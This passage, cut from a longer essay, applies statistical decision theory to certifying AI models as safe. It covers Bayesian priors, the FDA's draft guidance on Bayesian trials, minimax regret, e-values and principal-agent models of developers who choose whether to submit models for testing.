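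Information has no value if it can't change the decision. At a loss ratio above 3,100, where even a clean record fails, 1,000 runs are worth doing only if the tester is prepared to do more. A test also has no value if the developer has already decided to release the model whatever the result.

The tester can also decide batch by batch, which saves runs when the early results are clear. Arjas and Gasbarra set out such a procedure for drug trials. At each look at the data, the investigators:

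1. approve the treatment if the posterior probability that it isn't better than the existing one (by a chosen margin) is below a limit;
2. give up if the posterior probability that it is better falls below a second limit;
3. otherwise continue, up to a maximum number of patients, after which they declare the trial inconclusive.

They can also stop early without a conclusion if the predicted costs of continuing exceed the gains. The first step uses the regulator's prior, because the regulator is guarding against false approvals, and the second uses the sponsor's, because the sponsor is spending its own money. In AI testing, a sceptical regulator could likewise set the prior for certifying a model and leave the developer to decide when to abandon it.

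Under a fixed δ, the tester has to tighten the pass mark to allow for the extra looks at the data, but a Bayesian tester doesn't, because the posterior depends on the data and not on how often anyone looked. If the prior is accurate and the tester certifies only models whose posterior probability of being unsafe is at most 1 percent, at most about 1 percent of certified models will be unsafe. This protection weakens when the prior is inaccurate, as in the simulations described earlier.

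### Checking how much the prior matters

Many people accept the arithmetic but reject the method because it needs a prior, and a developer will tend to prefer an optimistic one. A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with several reasonable priors to see whether the decision changes.

With 1,000 runs and a loss ratio of 100, the tester can allow at most three harms if 10 percent of submitted models are unsafe, two if half are, and none if 90 percent are. A model therefore passes under all three priors if it does no harm, and fails under all three if it does harm four or more times. People who disagree about which of these priors to use will reach different decisions only if there are one to three harms. In that case they can collect more data, which is usually easier than agreeing on a prior.

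The prior odds, O, multiply L in the formula for clean trials, so they too have only a logarithmic effect on the number required. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, moving from even odds to nine to one against the model raises the requirement from 915 clean trials to 1,351. The tester needs to know only the product of L and O, not each value separately.

The shape of a prior spread over all harm rates can also affect the decision, even when nobody means to favour either side. After 299 clean runs, a prior under which every harm rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely gives a 4.9 percent probability that the rate is above 1 percent. That is almost the same as the δ of 5 percent in the usual test, so the two methods would agree. But Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 percent and gives a probability of only 1.4 percent.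 At a loss ratio of 20, the first prior leads to a refusal and the second to a pass.

The first prior also gives the model a 99 percent chance of being unsafe, which few people would call neutral. Evidence about similar models, where it exists, would be a better basis for a prior. Ng and Imbens build their priors from earlier experiments, assuming that the effects of different policies are related but not identical. In a survey of more than 70 real experiments, this approach raised the rate of significant effects by 38 percent. They also tried assuming that all the policies had the same effect, but this pulled every estimate close to zero, and they considered it unreasonable.

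A developer could use the test record of its previous model in a similar way, but should discount it. At full weight, the old record could be enough to certify the new model before anyone had tested it. If the old model had 10,000 clean runs and each counts for a tenth of a run of the new model, the prior is worth 1,000 runs.

### The FDA's draft guidance

Drug regulators have had to decide how much of this to allow. In January 2026 the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) set out its position in a non-binding draft, open for comment. Under a Bayesian design, a trial usually succeeds if the posterior probability that the drug's benefit exceeds some minimum is above a threshold c. The draft describes three ways to choose c:

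- **Match the Type I error rate.** The company sets c so that a useless drug would still pass at most 2.5 percent of the time. This suits trials that use Bayesian methods to handle a complicated design, without bringing in outside evidence.
- **Read the posterior directly.** If the probability that the drug works is 98 percent, the regulator asks whether a 2 percent chance that it doesn't is small enough in this case. The prior must then be an accurate summary of the existing evidence.
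- **Minimise expected loss.** The threshold depends on the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting a good one, and can include side effects, the seriousness of the disease, and whether other treatments exist.

The third is Isakov and colleagues' approach, although the draft gives no loss ratios and doesn't recommend a level for any disease. The draft also says that a false positive in a Bayesian analysis is conditional on a positive conclusion, so the relevant number is the share of approved drugs that don't work.

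The second and third options matter because a limit on the Type I error rate can stop the prior from affecting the decision. In the example with a loss ratio of 10 and 1,000 runs, the tester could allow four harms if one model in ten was unsafe and two if nine in ten were. With δ also limited to 1 percent, the tester could allow only two in either case, because allowing three would put δ just above the limit. Evidence from earlier models that only one in ten was unsafe would then make no difference. James Travis, an FDA statistician, makes the general point in the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that the default Type I criterion may not be appropriate when a trial borrows information from elsewhere.

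Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports a stronger objection from the statistician Frank Harrell, who thinks that tying Bayesian decisions to Type I error causes confusion and that decision-makers need posterior probabilities. Ji is more cautious and says the exact effect of combining Bayesian decisions with Type I error is unclear.

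A company that wants to drop the Type I limit needs the FDA's agreement. Under the draft, it must fix the prior in advance, justify it, and show that it didn't leave out unfavourable studies. It should also simulate the trial under pessimistic assumptions and estimate how often an approval would be wrong if the prior were mistaken. If several related drugs have already failed, the draft suggests considering a sceptical prior.

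Regulators have already accepted some borrowing. The main analysis of the final trial for Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, included data from an earlier, smaller trial of the same product. The draft advises more caution about using adult trials to approve drugs for children, because the adult results would often be enough for approval whatever happened in the children's trial. It suggests giving the adult results less weight.

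A new AI model is often closer to the second case, since it may have abilities the previous one lacked. The developer also usually knows more than the tester about how the two models differ, and has a reason to understate the differences. Until testers have a record of how well such priors predict harm, it makes sense for them to report δ alongside the posterior probability, and to keep a limit on δ when the prior comes mainly from the developer.

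## Deciding without an agreed prior or a fixed loss

A Bayesian tester needs a prior and a loss ratio. A developer and a regulator may never agree on the prior, and it may be that no one knows how bad a harm is until testers have seen examples of it. *Minimax* rules need no prior because they minimize the worst-case expected loss. A newer tool, the *e-value*, lets people set the loss after seeing the data.

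### Minimax loss and minimax regret

Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit of 20 if it is safe and a loss of 10 if it is unsafe, while refusing to release it changes nothing.

| | Model is unsafe | Model is safe | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −10 | +20 | −10 | 10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

*Minimax loss*, which economists usually call maximin, picks the action with the least bad worst outcome. Here that action is refusal, even if the benefit were 20 million. The rule rules out every model that might do more harm than good, because such a model's worst outcome is below zero.

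Refusing every model is still the best choice under the rule, even when a test is available. Almost any test that sometimes passes safe models will also sometimes pass an unsafe one, so its expected outcome for an unsafe model is below zero, which is worse than refusing. Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 for this reason, as Manski (2019) recounts in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*.

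Savage proposed *minimax regret* instead, which means choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret is how far it falls short of the best action in the true state. Refusing a safe model has a regret of 20 and releasing an unsafe one has a regret of 10, so under this rule we would release the model.

With a test, regret is the probability of a wrong decision times its loss. If a false refusal has a loss of 1, regret is L × δ for an unsafe model and β for a safe one. The rule picks the pass mark that makes the larger of the two as small as possible. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, the unsafe model has a 1 percent harm rate and the safe one 0.2 percent. At a loss ratio of 100, allowing two harms gives a regret of 0.27 for the unsafe model and 0.32 for the safe one. Allowing three raises the unsafe model's regret to 1.0, and allowing one raises the safe model's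 to 0.59, so two is best. A Bayesian who thinks half of submitted models are unsafe would choose the same pass mark.

The two rules disagree at a loss ratio of 10,000. This Bayesian would refuse every model, but minimax regret passes a model with a clean record, because that policy has a maximum regret of 0.86, compared with 1 for refusing every model. A Bayesian would agree only if they thought at most 24 percent of submitted models were unsafe. Minimax regret can therefore lead to the same decision as an optimistic prior, even though it doesn't require anyone to state a prior.

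### The case against tests for choosing treatments

Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov argued in 2016 that doctors should use minimax regret instead of hypothesis tests to choose treatments. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, repeats their reasons. The theory of testing gives no reason why the chance of a Type I error should be 5 percent and the chance of a Type II error 10 or 20 percent. It doesn't account for how much patients lose from each error, and it covers only two treatments, though doctors often have several.

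In an example from Manski's 2019 paper, patients with a deadly cancer live on average one year with the usual treatment and either four months or five years with a new one. A test with the usual error rates has a regret of 1/30 of a year if the new treatment is worse (a 5 percent chance of losing eight months) and 4/5 of a year if it is better (a 20 percent chance of losing four years). Swapping the two error rates cuts the largest regret from 4/5 to 1/5 of a year.

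This argument doesn't support lenient tests in general. If the new treatment could shorten patients' lives by four years or extend them by eight months, the usual error rates would be better. Safety testers are more often in that position, since a false certification is usually the worse mistake.

Manski and Tetenov also studied trials with 145 patients per group, in which each treatment either succeeds or fails. Choosing a treatment by a test at the 5 percent level has a largest regret of 0.05, or five successes lost per hundred patients, compared with 0.01 for choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) points out that regret also extends to choices among several treatments, and to patients who differ in ways a doctor can observe.

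### The weight behind a conventional level

A rule that picks whichever option did better treats a loss from a new treatment as no worse than forgoing an equal gain. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, instead weights regret from Type I errors differently from regret from Type II errors. The usual calculation assumes a normally distributed result and a loss proportional to how much worse the chosen treatment is.

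If regret from Type I and Type II errors is weighted equally, the minimax regret rule is to approve any treatment whose estimated benefit is above zero, which amounts to a 50 percent significance level. According to Tetenov's 2017 lecture slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, a 5 percent level makes sense only if regret from Type I errors counts 102 times as much as regret from Type II errors. The same calculation gives a weight of about 970 for a 1 percent level and about 34 for a 10 percent level.

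The weights are this high because false approvals at the 5 percent level do little expected harm in this model. A treatment only slightly worse than the old one passes almost 5 percent of the time but does patients very little harm, and a much worse one hardly ever passes. The largest regret is about 0.008 standard errors of the trial result for bad treatments and 0.84 for good ones.

The weight is lower if every false approval carries the same loss, however bad the treatment is. A test at the 5 percent level has a 95 percent chance of rejecting a treatment that is barely better than the old one. The worst-case expected losses from the two errors are equal when the loss from a false approval is 19 times the loss from a false refusal, because 19 × 5 percent is 95 percent. At the 1 percent level, the ratio is 99.

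A 5 percent level can therefore imply a ratio of 19 or 102, and with two reference models and an even prior it is never best for a ratio above 3.9. To work out what a level implies, a tester has to say how the loss grows as a model gets further over the limit. For rude answers, a model slightly over the limit does only slightly more harm, so the proportional version is the natural one, and under it a 5 percent level is very strict.

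### When more data can't settle the question

More test runs reduce errors due to chance, but some uncertainty remains however many runs the tester does. Manski's 2026 paper is mainly about this problem, which econometricians call *partial identification*. The data and the assumptions people can defend narrow the answer to a range, and more data of the same kind won't narrow it further.

Suppose a judge can classify 95 percent of a model's outputs and finds that 0.1 percent of those are harmful. If none of the other outputs are harmful, the overall harm rate is 0.095 percent, and if all of them are, it is 5.095 percent. With a harm limit of 1 percent, the model could be well under the limit or at about five times the limit, and a million more runs with the same judge wouldn't show which.

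A common solution is to assume that the unclassified outputs are like the classified ones, which would let the model pass easily. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside well-run randomised experiments. It looks especially doubtful here, because the outputs a judge can't classify may well be the borderline ones.

Manski mainly argues that people can act without accepting either hypothesis. He criticises philosophers who write about inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, for assuming that scientists must do one or the other. A decision-maker can keep the whole range of possibilities and choose the action whose largest regret across that range is smallest.

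Suppose this model's benefits exactly offset its harms at a harm rate of 1 percent, and its net value falls linearly as the rate rises. In percentage points, that value is between +0.905 and −4.095. The largest possible regret is therefore 0.905 for refusing the model and 4.095 for releasing it, so refusing is better by this measure. If the developer can release the model to only some users, Manski's formula for dividing patients between two treatments gives a share of 18 percent, which reduces the largest regret to 0.74. Partial release works when harm grows with the number of users, but not when a single user could cause most of it.

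### Objections to minimax regret

Bayesians object that the rule's choice between two actions can depend on a third action that nobody takes. Suppose we add the option of retraining the model to the first table. Retraining is worth 12 if the model is unsafe, because it removes the harm, and −5 if the model is safe, because it spoils a good model.

| | Model is unsafe | Model is safe | Largest regret before adding retraining | Largest regret after |
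|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −10 | +20 | 10 | 22 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Retrain | +12 | −5 | – | 25 |

Adding the option to retrain changes the rule's result from release to refusal, even though retraining has the largest regret of the three and nothing about release or refusal has changed. A Bayesian who compares only release and refusal prefers release whenever the probability that the model is unsafe is below two thirds, whether or not retraining is possible.

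A defender of regret can reply that the new option does matter, because once retraining is possible, releasing an unsafe model also means missing a chance to fix it, which makes the mistake worse. The Bayesian also avoids the problem only by using a prior, which the parties couldn't agree on. Manski doesn't object to averaging over a prior when someone has a credible one.

This reply explains why the answer changes, but people could still exploit the change. A developer who wants a release could list an option that would be excellent if the model were safe, which raises the regret of refusing. A regulator who uses the rule should therefore fix the list of actions before the test and exclude anything the developer couldn't really do.

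Another criticism is that a plan made before the data arrive can look unreasonable afterwards. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) compares minimax regret with hypothesis tests in an experiment on giving people information. In 18 subgroups, minimax regret withheld information that a test would have provided, at the 5 percent level in two subgroups and at the 10 percent level in 16. In many of these subgroups, the groups being compared differed in size. In most disagreements, though, the test withheld the information and minimax regret provided it, sometimes even when the estimated effect was negative.

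Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, notes that the worst case is often an extreme distribution that would be implausible in practice, and suggests recalculating it after the data have ruled out some possibilities. For a safety test, the worst case depends heavily on which harm rates the tester considers possible, and people can disagree about that almost as much as about a prior.

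### Choosing the level after seeing the results

To use minimax regret, testers still have to specify how bad each error would be, and sometimes they learn this only during testing. Testers checking a chatbot for wrong dosage advice might expect its errors to cause upset stomachs, then find that some answers could kill. Good results can also raise the stakes. Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, gives the example of a vaccine trial meant to decide whether to vaccinate people over 60. If the vaccine does very well and the virus spreads faster than expected, officials may consider vaccinating everyone over 40.

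If a tester looks at the p-value and then uses the strictest level that it meets, the true error rate is that of the most lenient level available, as Chugg, Lardy and colleagues point out in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025). The developer who chose between 5 and 10 percent after the test had the same problem.

Suppose a tester reports a level of 0.5 percent when the p-value is at or below 0.5 percent, and 5 percent when it is between 0.5 and 5 percent. If the p-values are exact, about 50 of 1,000 models at the harm limit will pass, 45 with a 5 percent certificate and 5 with a 0.5 percent certificate. Buyers who accept an average loss of 1 per model might rely on a 5 percent certificate where a mistake causes a loss of 20, and on a 0.5 percent certificate where it causes a loss of 200. Their total loss is then 45 × 20 plus 5 × 200, or 1,900. That is 1.9 per model, nearly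 twice what they accepted.

Hemerik and Koning (2025), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, also get 1.9 as the average ratio of the true error rate to the reported level. If the tester can choose any level, the average is infinite. They warn that the campaign to lower the usual level from 5 to 0.5 percent could cause this problem if only some journals adopt the new level, because researchers could choose a journal after seeing their p-value. They think significance tests work in practice because nearly everyone in a field uses the same level.

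AI certification already uses several levels. A developer who could choose among 10, 5 and 1 percent after the test would have an average ratio of 2.3. Hemerik and Koning's simplest remedy is to register the level before the experiment, which works if the tester knows the stakes by then. They also mention Bayesian methods and e-values, of which only the Bayesian methods need a prior.

### How e-values work

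An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In a safety test, the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, so a large e-value is evidence that it is safe. If the tester fixes δ in advance and passes a model when the e-value is at least 1/δ, an unsafe model passes with probability at most δ, by Markov's inequality.

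Grünwald shows that e-values also work when the loss isn't fixed in advance. Before the test, the tester sets a limit on the average loss they will accept from false certification. After the test, they divide the loss a false certification would cause by this limit, and release the model only if the resulting ratio is no larger than the e-value. If the model is unsafe, the ratio of actual loss to the limit is then zero if the model is withheld and at most the e-value if it is released. Since the e-value averages at most 1 for unsafe models, the average loss is at most the limit. This holds however the loss was set, even if someone chose it because of the results.

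The p-value version of this rule, which allows a loss of up to 1/p times the budget, gives no such protection. Grünwald considers three actions with losses of 20, 100 and 500 times the budget if the null hypothesis is true. Taking the strongest action that the p-value seems to allow then leads to an average loss of 2.6 times the budget, and adding more actions can raise this average without limit. He also proves that, when the loss may depend on the data, any rule that stays within the budget and can't be improved on must use an e-value.

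The likelihood ratio is the simplest e-value. For the two reference models above, it starts at 1. Each harmless run multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each harmful run multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. For a model with a harm rate of exactly 1 percent, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.008 + 0.01 × 0.2, which is 1. For a worse model, the average is below 1 because harmful runs are more common. The ratio is therefore an e-value for every model whose harm rate is at or above the limit.

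| Harms in 1,000 runs | Cost that 1/p would seem to allow, in budgets | Cost that the e-value allows, in budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23,000 | 3,100 |
| 1 | 2,100 | 620 |
| 2 | 370 | 120 |
| 3 | 99 | 24 |
| 4 | 35 | 4.8 |

Suppose a model causes two harms during testing, and the testers then learn how large the loss from a false certification would be. They can release the model if the loss would be 100 budgets but should refuse if it would be 200, although the p-value seems to justify release for losses up to 370. The difference matters if people always raise the stakes as far as the evidence seems to permit. For a model exactly at the limit, doing this with p-values whenever there are four or fewer harms gives an average loss of 4.1 budgets. With e-values, the average is 0.95.

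If the budget equals the loss from one false refusal, this is the same as the posterior-odds rule with an even prior. So the budget partly substitutes for a prior, and somebody still has to choose it. The tester must also choose the safe reference model before seeing the data. If testing reveals a new kind of harm, rather than new facts about how bad a known harm is, the tester needs fresh data to test for it.

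### What e-values guarantee and what they cost

Chugg and colleagues caution that the guarantee covers the average loss, not the chance of error at the level someone ends up using. A certificate that reports a level of 0.5 percent, chosen after the test, doesn't mean that unsafe models with such certificates are that rare.

Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one. It requires only that the ratio of the true error rate to the reported level be at most 1 on average. He proves that this is the only standard that meets three conditions. It must depend only on how often each decision occurs. It must agree with the ordinary definition when the level is fixed. And if someone picks among tests without looking at the data, the result must be valid when all the tests are valid and invalid when none is.

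Other researchers require only that the chance of a false rejection be no higher than the average level. The tester who switched between 0.5 and 5 percent would almost meet this standard, since the error rate is 5 percent and the average level is 4.98 percent. Yet buyers who relied on those certificates lost nearly twice their budget. Koning's standard is better when people risk more on a stricter certificate, and they usually want a stricter one because they plan to risk more.

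The main drawback of e-values is lower power. At a fixed level of 5 percent, the ordinary test allows four harms in 1,000 runs and refuses the safe reference model 5 percent of the time. The e-value has to reach 20, which allows only three harms and raises the refusal rate to 14 percent. At 0.1 percent, the ordinary test allows one harm and the e-value allows none, so refusals rise from 59 to 86 percent. In a standard problem with normal data, Grünwald finds that 95 percent confidence intervals based on e-values are about 1.4 times as wide as the usual ones, so matching the usual width takes about twice as much data.

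Part of this drawback comes from also allowing testers to stop early or continue testing, which they can do because they can multiply the e-values from successive batches. For many statistical problems, though, nobody has yet developed a good e-value. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, note that the term "e-value" is only about five years old.

A tester who fixes the level in advance loses nothing by using an e-value that equals 1/δ if the ordinary test passes the model and zero otherwise. At a δ of 5 percent, this e-value is 20 whether the model caused four harms or none, so even a perfect record can't justify a use in which a mistake would cause a loss of 21 budgets. If the tester knows before starting how severe the harm would be, the ordinary test at a fixed level is better. The likelihood ratio has lower power, but it is worth using when the severity is uncertain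 or when a good result would lead people to use the model for something riskier.

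## Developers who choose whether to submit a model

The methods described so far treat the set of submitted models as fixed. But developers choose which models to submit, and a lenient test gives them more reason to submit an unsafe one. Changing δ therefore affects how many unsafe models are submitted as well as how often each one passes. Economists call this a *principal-agent* problem, in which a principal (here the regulator) sets rules for an agent (the developer) who knows more and wants something different.

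### When an unsafe model isn't worth submitting

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, describes testing as a game:

1. The regulator announces a pass mark and commits to it.
2. The developer, who knows whether the model is safe, decides whether to pay a cost c to have it tested.
3. The test produces a result, which depends partly on luck.
4. The developer gains b if the model passes and nothing if it fails. The cost c is gone either way.

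An unsafe model passes with probability at most δ, so its developer can expect a profit of at most δb − c. This is negative whenever

δ < c/b.

At such a level, a developer who cares about expected profit won't submit a model they know to be unsafe. Safe models pass more often, so many of their developers can still profit.

This level is also minimax for the regulator. The regulator never gets more than zero from an unsafe model, and gets exactly zero if the model fails or is never submitted, so no rule can have a worst case above zero. If δ is below c/b, developers don't submit unsafe models, and safe ones can't take the regulator below zero, so the worst case is exactly zero. In the previous section, the minimax rule was to refuse every model, because unsafe ones were submitted whatever the rule was. Here the regulator can pass some models and still have a worst case of zero.

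A level much stricter than c/b gives the same protection but turns away more safe models. A Bayesian regulator would set the level slightly above c/b. In Tetenov's model, the only harmful products this attracts are barely harmful, and every good product becomes more likely to pass. That argument fails if a model just over the limit already does serious damage. The Bayesian level also falls towards c/b as the regulator becomes more pessimistic about what developers might submit, and there are reasons for pessimism. Bad ideas are easy to produce, and once a strict test is in place, nobody can see how many it deters.

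### A billion-dollar drug

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a drug trial costs $10 million. A useless drug passes 5 percent of the time and a good one 80 percent. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to make $40 million (5 percent of $1 billion, minus the $10 million cost).

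With 20 useless drugs for every good one, 56 percent of approved drugs would then be useless. To deter these companies, the regulator needs a level below 1 percent. At 0.9 percent, the useless share falls to zero because the companies know which drugs are useless and stop submitting them. If they kept submitting the same drugs and power stayed at 80 percent, the share would be 18 percent.

The ratio c/b varies widely among real drugs. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) puts it at around 15 percent for an average late-stage trial. Tetenov's lecture slides give 2.7 percent for drugs in the top tenth by sales. Bates and colleagues assume a cheaper programme, costing $50 million in total. Under the usual requirement of two successful trials, a useless drug loses money on average if approval is worth $10 billion, but has an expected profit of $13 million if approval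 is worth $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, the $10 billion drug would have an expected profit of $444 million.

They therefore worry about the loose levels that Isakov and colleagues recommend for some diseases, because that analysis leaves out which drugs companies would submit. At the 27.9 percent level for pancreatic cancer, a useless drug is worth testing for a company whenever approval brings in more than 3.6 times the cost of the trial.

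### Applying the formula to an AI evaluation

For an AI model, c includes only costs that the developer avoids by not submitting, such as fees, computing time for the test and payments to experts. Training costs don't count because the developer has already spent the money. Delay reduces b but doesn't add to c, since a model that nobody submits earns nothing in the meantime. The gain b is the extra profit from releasing this model instead of taking the next best option, such as fixing it first.

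The figures below are illustrative and don't come from real evaluations.

| Evaluation | Cost (c) | Gain from passing (b) | Ceiling on δ (c/b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 automated runs, small product | $1,000 | $1 million | 0.1% |
| 1,000 automated runs, leading model | $1,000 | $1 billion | 0.0001% |
| Expert red-teaming, leading model | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| Trial with human participants, leading model | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |

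The usual 5 percent level is too lenient in every row of the table. Cheap tests need the strictest levels because a developer has little to lose by trying, but they are also easy to extend. For a 1 percent harm limit, 1,375 clean runs are enough for a δ of one in a million.

The regulator can also raise c. A $50 million fee would raise the ceiling for the leading model to 5 percent, but it would shut out every developer who stood to gain less than that. A deposit that developers lose only if their model fails would be less of a burden. To deter developers from submitting an unsafe model at the 5 percent level, the deposit would have to be about $53 million. The developer of a safe model that fails 5 percent of the time would then lose only $2.6 million on average, though a small company might struggle to raise the deposit.

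### Contracts based on the evidence

A regulator may not know how much a developer stands to gain. Bates and colleagues address this with *statistical contracts*. The developer pays c and chooses, from a menu, a rule that turns the test result into a cap on profit. If the average cap for an unsafe product is at most c under every rule on the menu, developers of unsafe products can't expect to profit. A cap that meets this condition is an e-value when divided by c. Bates and colleagues prove that a menu protects the regulator in the worst case if and only if every rule on it produces such a cap.

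If a test costs $1 million and uses the likelihood-ratio e-value for 1,000 runs from the previous section, the developer could earn up to $3.1 billion from a model with no harms in those runs, $120 million from one with two harms, and $4.8 million from one with four.

If the regulator offers every such rule, a developer who can earn at most R does best with an all-or-nothing test at the level c/R. Overstating R would mean a stricter test and a profit cap higher than the developer can reach, while understating it would cap profits below R. The developer therefore picks the right level even if the regulator doesn't know R. However, the regulator must be able to cap profits, which the FDA doesn't do.

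Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI providers in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* and find a problem with checklists. Suppose a provider has one model that gives bad medical advice in 1.8 percent of uses and another that gives bad legal advice equally often. If the limit for each harm is 1 percent, both models fail. But if the provider sends each request to one of them at random, each harm occurs in 0.9 percent of uses, and the combined service meets both limits. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can keep out every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one only if mixing non-compliant models always gives a non-compliant result. A single harm limit meets this condition, but a checklist often doesn't. The regulator can ban such mixtures, but it would then refuse some services that meet every limit.

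### Developers who choose the size of the test

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) also let the developer choose the sample size. The developer pays a fixed cost to enter and a further cost for each sample. They find a critical significance level below which no bad product enters. A stricter level would only keep out good products, so the best level in their model is never below the critical one. For cancer drugs with revenue of about $5 billion, the critical level is between 10 and 20 percent.

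This analysis counts a good product that is never submitted as an error, just like one that fails. A regulator who looks only at test results doesn't see the products that were never submitted, and so can misjudge the effect of changing the confidence level. Loosening the level never makes a particular good product less likely to pass, even if its developer responds by running a smaller trial. But it can lower the pass rate among the good products that are submitted, because it attracts some that are only slightly better than the existing standard and often fail.

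In one of their simulations, a product needed a success rate above 50 percent to count as good. When typical products had a rate of about 53 percent, failures among good entrants rose as the level was loosened. With typical rates around 62 percent, failures first rose and then fell, and with rates around 67 percent they only fell. More good products were reaching the market even when failures rose, so a regulator who saw the rise might wrongly conclude that the looser level was hurting good products.

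### Testing in stages

Developers may also want to stop testing once the results look good. With an ordinary test, this gives an unsafe model many chances to pass. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends statistical contracts to this case. When the regulator pays out only at the end, a contract ensures that developers of unsafe products can't expect to profit, no matter when they stop, if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that is an e-value at any stopping point.

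The regulator can also let a developer earn some profit before full release. Suppose entry costs $1 million, and the regulator allows $10 million of profit from a limited release once the evidence reaches 20 and another $500 million from a full release once it reaches 1,000. An unsafe model ever reaches those levels with probability at most 1/20 and 1/1,000, so its developer can expect at most $500,000 from each release, which adds up to no more than the entry fee. Without the limited release, the regulator could have allowed $1 billion from the full one. Early access therefore lowers the profit a developer can earn from full release, even when its model is good.

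In this version the developer pays only on entry. An earlier version by Bates and colleagues allows a payment in each round but fixes the maximum number of rounds in advance.

### Developers who don't know their model is unsafe

The ceiling c/b keeps out developers who know their model is unsafe, but many don't know. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, show that the decision to submit still reveals something. A developer who submits must expect to pass with probability at least c/b, or they would expect to lose money. The chance that the model is unsafe and also passes is at most δ. Dividing the second by the first gives

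probability that a certified model is unsafe ≤ δb/c.

With a $10 million test and a $1 billion gain, this bound is 90 percent at a δ of 0.9 percent, so a δ just under the ceiling guarantees very little. For drugs, Bates and colleagues suggest setting δ to a quarter of c/b, which limits useless drugs to 25 percent of approvals. They accept such a high share because rejecting a good drug usually does more harm than approving a useless one. With AI models, approving a dangerous one is more likely to do the greater harm, and limiting dangerous models to 1 percent of approvals would require a δ of 0.01 percent.

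*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) tightens the bound and extends it to developers who dislike risk. If a test costs 10 and passing brings 25, the bound at a δ of 20 percent falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. When the gain is a hundred times the cost, the improvement is negligible.

Both bounds rely on the developer's own beliefs, which may be too optimistic. Bates and colleagues prove a version that doesn't rely on those beliefs, but it assumes that developers as a group don't lose money on their submissions. That assumption could be false for years if patient investors keep funding overoptimistic companies through their losses.

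Developers may also gamble by submitting a product that they think is probably bad. Tetenov shows that the c/b rule still works for uncertain developers under certain conditions, including that the gain from approval doesn't rise ever more steeply with quality. In a counterexample, approval brings the developer nothing if the product is bad, 1 if it is neutral and 10 if it is good, and the test costs 0.5. A developer who is 90 percent sure that the product is bad still expects a profit of 0.34, although the regulator expects a loss. AI products could easily have payoffs like this, since a few big successes can earn far more than everything else.

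### Liability and repeated attempts

An unsafe model may also earn less after release. If lawsuits would cost its developer $800 million on average, a gain of $1 billion shrinks to $200 million, and the ceiling for a $10 million test rises from 1 to 5 percent. Customers can also reduce the gain. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on a model pay more for a safer one because they bear some of the costs when it goes wrong. That analysis leaves out catastrophic risks. Liability also deters these less, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

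Repeated attempts don't help the developer if each one costs c. At a δ of 0.9 percent, the developer of an unsafe model loses $1 million on average each time it pays $10 million for a chance at $1 billion, so making twenty attempts only increases the expected loss. If one payment covers twenty attempts, however, δ has to be below about 0.05 percent for the developer to expect a loss. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach a similar conclusion about studies that test several hypotheses in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*. A correction like Bonferroni's is appropriate when the cost of a study doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses, and no correction is necessary when the cost grows in proportion to that number.

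For AI models, the second attempt often costs much less than the first. A developer who has the test prompts can also run them in private and submit only a version that passes. That version's chance of passing the official test may then be far above δ, and no value of c/b based on the official fee will deter the developer.

### A ceiling that leaves out the public harm

The ratio c/b does not depend on how much damage an unsafe model would do. This matters because some developers are mistaken about which models are unsafe. If they always knew, they would never submit an unsafe one.

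Suppose two models each cost $10 million to test and would each earn $1 billion, so the ceiling on δ is 1 percent for both. One might be rude to users, and the other might help someone build a weapon. If wrongly certifying the second is 100,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, and half of submitted models are unsafe, the best δ is at most 0.001 percent. The regulator should use that figure, not the ceiling. Deterrence may reduce the share of submitted models that are unsafe, which would justify a somewhat higher δ, but the regulator needs evidence of this first.

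For the rude chatbot, the costs of the two errors might justify a δ of 20 percent. But at that level, a developer who knew the chatbot was unsafe would expect to make $190 million by submitting it. Unless such models are rare, the regulator should keep δ below 1 percent or make failing more expensive.

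## Who sets the losses and the acceptable risk

Someone has to decide whether releasing a dangerous model is 10 times or 100,000 times as bad as holding back a safe one. The person who runs the test prompts has no special authority to make that judgement. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave such judgements to others, and their answers correspond to different ways of reporting a safety test.

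### The argument from inductive risk

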